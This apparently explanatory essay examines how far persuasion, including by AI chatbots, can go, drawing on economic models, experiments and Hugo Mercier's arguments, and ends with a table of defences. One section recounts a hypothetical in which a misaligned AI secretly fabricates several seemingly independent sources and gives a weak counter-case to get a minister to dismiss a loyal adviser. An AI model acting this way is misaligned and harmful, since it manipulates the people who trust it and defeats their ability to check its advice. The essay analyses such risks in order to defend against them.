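Some departures from the model protect people. Many of us, for example, change our minds less than the evidence warrants. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) models a person who moves only part of the way from her old belief to the one a rational person would reach. If the judge moves halfway, the prosecutor needs evidence that would make a rational judge 70% sure of guilt, and can use a single test to convict at most 0.3/0.7 ≈ 43% of defendants.

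But a stubborn judge also underreacts to evidence of innocence. A negative test proves innocence, yet she still thinks guilt is 15% likely, so the prosecutor can try again. A second test designed in the same way would lead her to convict about 3% of the people cleared by the first, raising the overall conviction rate to about 45%. Azrieli and Das show that persuaders often gain from such sequences, although their power stays limited however long they continue.

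High stakes also protect people. If the judge convicted only when at least 90% sure of guilt, the limit would fall from 60% to 33%. But Robertson finds that even when a judge's fear of convicting the innocent is extreme compared with the fear of acquitting the guilty, the prosecutor still gains, provided the prosecutor doesn't underestimate it.

Other departures from the model help the persuader. The prosecutor in the model can't lie or hide results. If he could, a rational judge would allow for it, but a trusting judge might convict everyone. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) finds a similar difference when a persuader wants people to give up a true belief that one thing causes another. A sophisticated audience keeps the belief because the persuader can never prove it wrong, but a naive audience may give it up if he can find a mistake elsewhere in its picture of the world, a tactic the paper calls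 "persuasion by nitpicking".

The most dangerous departure is to treat connected sources as independent. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, show that it can remove the limit entirely. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and three sources are each right two-thirds of the time. A persuader who controls them all wants people to believe the opposite of the truth. Half the time he has all three tell the truth. The other half, two of them lie and one tells the truth. Each source is still right as often as its reputation suggests:

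1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3

Half the time, readers see two sources contradict a third and end up two-thirds sure of a falsehood. The persuader could achieve this only a third of the time with a single source, but two-thirds of the time with ten and almost always with enough sources. Readers who knew about the scheme would never be deceived, since they could infer from any disagreement that the majority was lying.

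Levy and colleagues call this a worst case because the persuader controls every source and the audience suspects nothing. Other errors do less damage. Levy and colleagues note that full manipulation is impossible in a similar example from Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, where the audience's only error is starting with the wrong belief.

The worst case resembles what Russian viewers faced when they checked one state channel against another. In a related paper, Levy and colleagues find that someone who owns several outlets can mislead readers who judge each outlet correctly on its own. The same could happen to someone who asks three chatbots for advice without knowing that one company's model runs all three.

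### More claims than anyone can read

A better persuader could also do more of what already works. In the British experiments, going from 12 claims per conversation to 37 added 4.2 points. If the relationship stayed logarithmic, the further gain from making n claims would be

gain = 4.2 × ln(n/37) / ln(37/12)

For a gain of 10 points, n is about 540 claims. The chatbots used about 51 words per claim, so 540 claims would take roughly 27,500 words. An adult who reads 240 words a minute would need nearly two hours to read them. If she never typed a reply, she would read about 3,400 words in 14 minutes, or 67 claims, which would add only 2 points.

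This is an illustration, not a forecast, since the experiments involved far fewer than 540 claims. The curve might flatten sooner as people get bored. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a rapid stream of claims might leave people "drowning in information", unable to tell what matters.

A persuader could get around the limit by making shorter claims. At 15 words per claim, a person could read about 227 claims in 14 minutes. On the same curve, that would add nearly 7 points if bare assertions persuaded as well as explained ones. A persuader could also choose better claims. The coached debaters did as well with fewer than five claims as the slowed AI did with 12. If that was because they chose better claims, an AI with the same judgement could gain about 3 points without writing more.

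Longer contact is the easiest way around the reading limit. At 37 claims per conversation, 540 claims would take about 15 conversations, or three and a half hours. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day could reach that number in a few weeks. This calculation assumes that the person forgets nothing and that the five-hundredth claim is as new to them as the fifth, but the opinions people formed in the experiments mostly faded. Even so, the limit applies only to a single sitting, so it offers little protection against a chatbot companion.

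Making models bigger looks like a slow way to make them more persuasive. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, adding 10 points would take almost two million times as much computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues expected near-future gains to come less from size than from training and instructions that make better use of information. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that persuasion training increased persuasiveness by up to 51% and instructions by up to 27%.

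Gains like these could turn 13 points into 20 or 25, enough to worry election officials, but they wouldn't make a convinced atheist join a church within days. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories of communication that predict hard psychological limits to persuasion, although nobody has measured those limits.

### The case for extreme persuasion

People who expect extreme persuasion usually imagine an AI with broader abilities and influence than a better debater would have. Some writers on AI safety argue that powerful misaligned AIs (systems with goals their developers did not intend) would be extremely persuasive without precautions. They imagine systems that outperform humans at all remote work and that politicians consult all day.

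In their main example, such an AI wants a minister to dismiss an adviser she has trusted for years. It has given her good advice for months, and ignoring some of it has hurt her. Now it tells her that the adviser is working against her. A think tank's report criticises his record, constituents write to complain, and a colleague remarks that he seems distracted. The AI wrote or influenced all three. When she asks the AI for the case in his favour, it gives her a weak one.

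The theory helps to show which parts of this story matter. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that he is disloyal, and would dismiss him at 50%. If the AI could only choose which true evidence to gather, and she knew it was trying to get rid of him, it would succeed at most 10% of the time. But suppose she hears accusations from six sources, each of which she thinks is twice as likely to accuse a disloyal adviser as a loyal one. If she takes them as independent, the odds of disloyalty go from 1 in 20 to

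2⁶ × 1/19 = 64/19, or about 77%

If all six repeat the same AI, she should count them as one source, like the news agencies that copied each other, and be only about 10% sure. The AI can mislead her this way without extraordinary eloquence if it helps produce most of what she reads.

Proponents think the AI could get most people to do something slightly outside the normal range, such as sacking a loyal adviser, but they don't expect it to convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. A few decisions of the first kind could still do great harm if people in powerful positions made them.

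One critic replied that politicians have always had technical advisers who exaggerate the threats in their own field, and democracies have survived. But a human adviser can't usually also write the think tank's report, summarise the reply to it and sort the minister's post. The critic also thought "persuasion" was the wrong word, because the story was about deferring to a competent machine. The critic has a point, since the minister might believe a much duller AI with the same record. Still, an AI that uses her trust to deceive her is manipulating her, even if its prose is plain.

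A lot must go wrong for this story to happen. The AI must keep a hidden aim for months, the people involved must not compare what they have been told, and other AI systems must either help or stay silent. The minister could also phone the adviser to check. Proponents say that a busy person often wouldn't bother, and offer some evidence that officials already repeat what AI tells them. British police banned an Israeli football team's fans from a match, citing a past visit by the team that an AI had invented. The mistake wasn't deliberate, but it shows that a false claim can get through an official process without any skill in persuasion.

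The other argument for expecting extreme persuasion is that companies can experiment on their users. *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that persuasion and engagement are well suited to machine learning because they give quick results and plenty of feedback. A test with a million people per message can reliably detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points, while a test with a thousand per message can only detect a difference of about 6 points. A company with 100 million users could compare 100 versions at once and keep improvements far too small for any university to detect.

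Thirty such improvements would total 6 points if their effects were additive, though they may overlap. The method also finds only improvements in outcomes that are measured. A company learns within seconds whether someone clicked, but it may take months to learn whether she changed her mind about a war. The adversary trained on human choices did well partly because each key press gave it an immediate result. We should therefore expect this kind of search to produce very effective sales pitches and habit-forming apps sooner than lasting political conversions.

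### Mercier's case that people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that most fears about mass persuasion are wrong because people are not very gullible. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he builds on the idea of epistemic vigilance, arguing that if listening to others usually harmed people, evolution would have made them stop. He thinks people are more likely to reject good information than to accept bad information. Nearly everyone who refuses vaccines has heard that they are safe and didn't believe it.

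Mercier (2017) reviewed religious missions, propaganda, election campaigns, advertising and rumours, and concluded that they generally change few minds. Beliefs that lead people to take risks or make sacrifices were even harder to spread. A man may happily repeat that the moon landings were fake, because he risks nothing by saying so, and still refuse to put his savings into a stranger's scheme.

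This fits much of the evidence on AI. In experiments, the largest effects were on views of policies that people had rarely thought about and on choices between unbranded products, while opinions of Trump and Harris hardly moved. It is also a reason for caution about what the experiments measured, since about the most costly choice in them was giving away part of a pound that people hadn't expected to receive.

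Mercier discusses the objection that our defences evolved in small groups and may not suit a world of professional marketing. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, compared such marketing to junk food, which exploits tastes that once kept people healthy. Mercier answered that even overweight people typically miss their calorie target by only about 10%, which he thought wasn't bad given the temptation. But eating 10% too much every day for years can make someone seriously ill, and a slight daily push from a chatbot might add up in the same way.

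Mercier argues that nobody will read another thousand articles written by AI, because attention is scarce. This argument has held up well for campaign texts and fake accounts, but it doesn't apply to an assistant that people choose to consult.

Mercier also said that if AI were to gain an advantage, it would probably come from personal conversation. The philosopher Peter Singer, for example, would presumably convince more people in person than through a book, because he could answer each person's objections. Mercier thought such conversations work but found it hard to see how anyone could hold them on a large scale, which chatbots now do. The interview took place before chatbots had beaten expert persuaders in experiments, and he admitted in it that he didn't know much about language models.

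Mercier's argument about reputation has held up better. People have known for decades that photographs can be faked, but they believe one in a good newspaper because the paper's reputation would suffer if it were fake. If AI made deception common and no trusted source remained, Mercier expects people would stop changing their minds. He and Wiblin agreed that the result would be indifference and stubbornness instead of mass conversion. This would defeat a persuader, but it would also lead people to ignore true warnings.

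The ways people evolved to judge each other are not guaranteed to work on a new kind of speaker such as an AI. People judge whether someone is competent, has their interests at heart and will answer for mistakes. An AI can easily be competent and sound kind, but it is much harder to hold to account than a person, because users can't put social pressure on it and would have to punish the company instead.

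### When persuaders compete

Mercier also expects rivals to expose lies. A town's only newspaper may print nonsense for years, but if the town has several, the others gain by pointing it out. AI persuaders could restrain each other in the same way. In the American, Canadian and Polish election experiments, chatbots could argue for either side, and a voter who had heard both might have ended up roughly where she began.

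That only works if she hears both. If two parties had equally good chatbots and each talked only to its own supporters, the effects would cancel out in the national average, but the two groups of supporters would drift further apart. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin reach a similar result in *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*. In their model, voters treat connected messages as independent, and competition between rival campaigns pushes the extremes further apart.

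Competition also matters less if a few companies supply all the persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI developers can decide which positions their models will argue for, so developers could gain power even if everyone had equal access. They also suggest that cheap persuasion might help a small charity against a richer opponent. Which effect is larger will depend on how many independent suppliers there are and whether people use more than one.

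Those who think extreme persuasion is possible worry that competing AI systems might collude, or that people would ignore a rival AI's warning. The second worry seems excessive, given how well an AI's rebuttal worked in the conspiracy experiment, though a rebuttal has to reach the person who talked to the persuading AI.

### Which defences would hold

Even a cleverer persuader has to work around defences that depend on facts about the audience, but defences that depend on the persuader being clumsy or easy to recognise may disappear as systems improve.

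| Defence | What it depends on | What a better persuader could do |
|---|---|---|
| Limited reading time | The audience | Come back tomorrow |
| Demanding strong evidence before a costly act | The audience | Fake the evidence, or ask for something cheaper |
| First-hand knowledge, such as the price of bread | The audience | Change the subject |
| Forgetting | The audience | Repeat the message, or act just before a vote |
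| Distrust of a hostile source | Recognising the persuader | Use another messenger |
| Spotting robotic voices, slogans and invented references | The persuader's mistakes | Stop making them |
| Lessons about manipulative techniques | The persuader using those techniques | Present calm, selective facts |

The defences in the first group are incomplete, but they force the persuader to accept a smaller or slower effect, or a different target. Those in the second group can fail suddenly. For example, a listener who has learned to recognise AI by its pauses has no protection once the pauses are gone.

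Most of what people learn from living under propaganda seems to belong in the second group, because it helps them only against sources they recognise. Knowing that several channels can have one owner is more useful, because it would also help against several chatbots that repeat the same source. But judging by the Russians who relied on confirmation from other outlets, experience alone doesn't teach many people to ask who owns each outlet.

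A general warning that a chatbot may try to persuade you falls between the two groups. It doesn't require you to spot a trick, so a more skilful persuader wouldn't automatically defeat it. But the people it protected in experiments had no long friendship with the chatbot, which might have led them to discount the warning.

Rules can also protect people who don't notice the manipulation. If a firm requires staff to call a known number before any large transfer, they don't need to recognise a fake finance director. A minister who must hear from an accused adviser before dismissing him gets at least one account that her AI did not write. A waiting period gives sudden enthusiasm time to fade, provided the persuader doesn't keep talking to the person during it.
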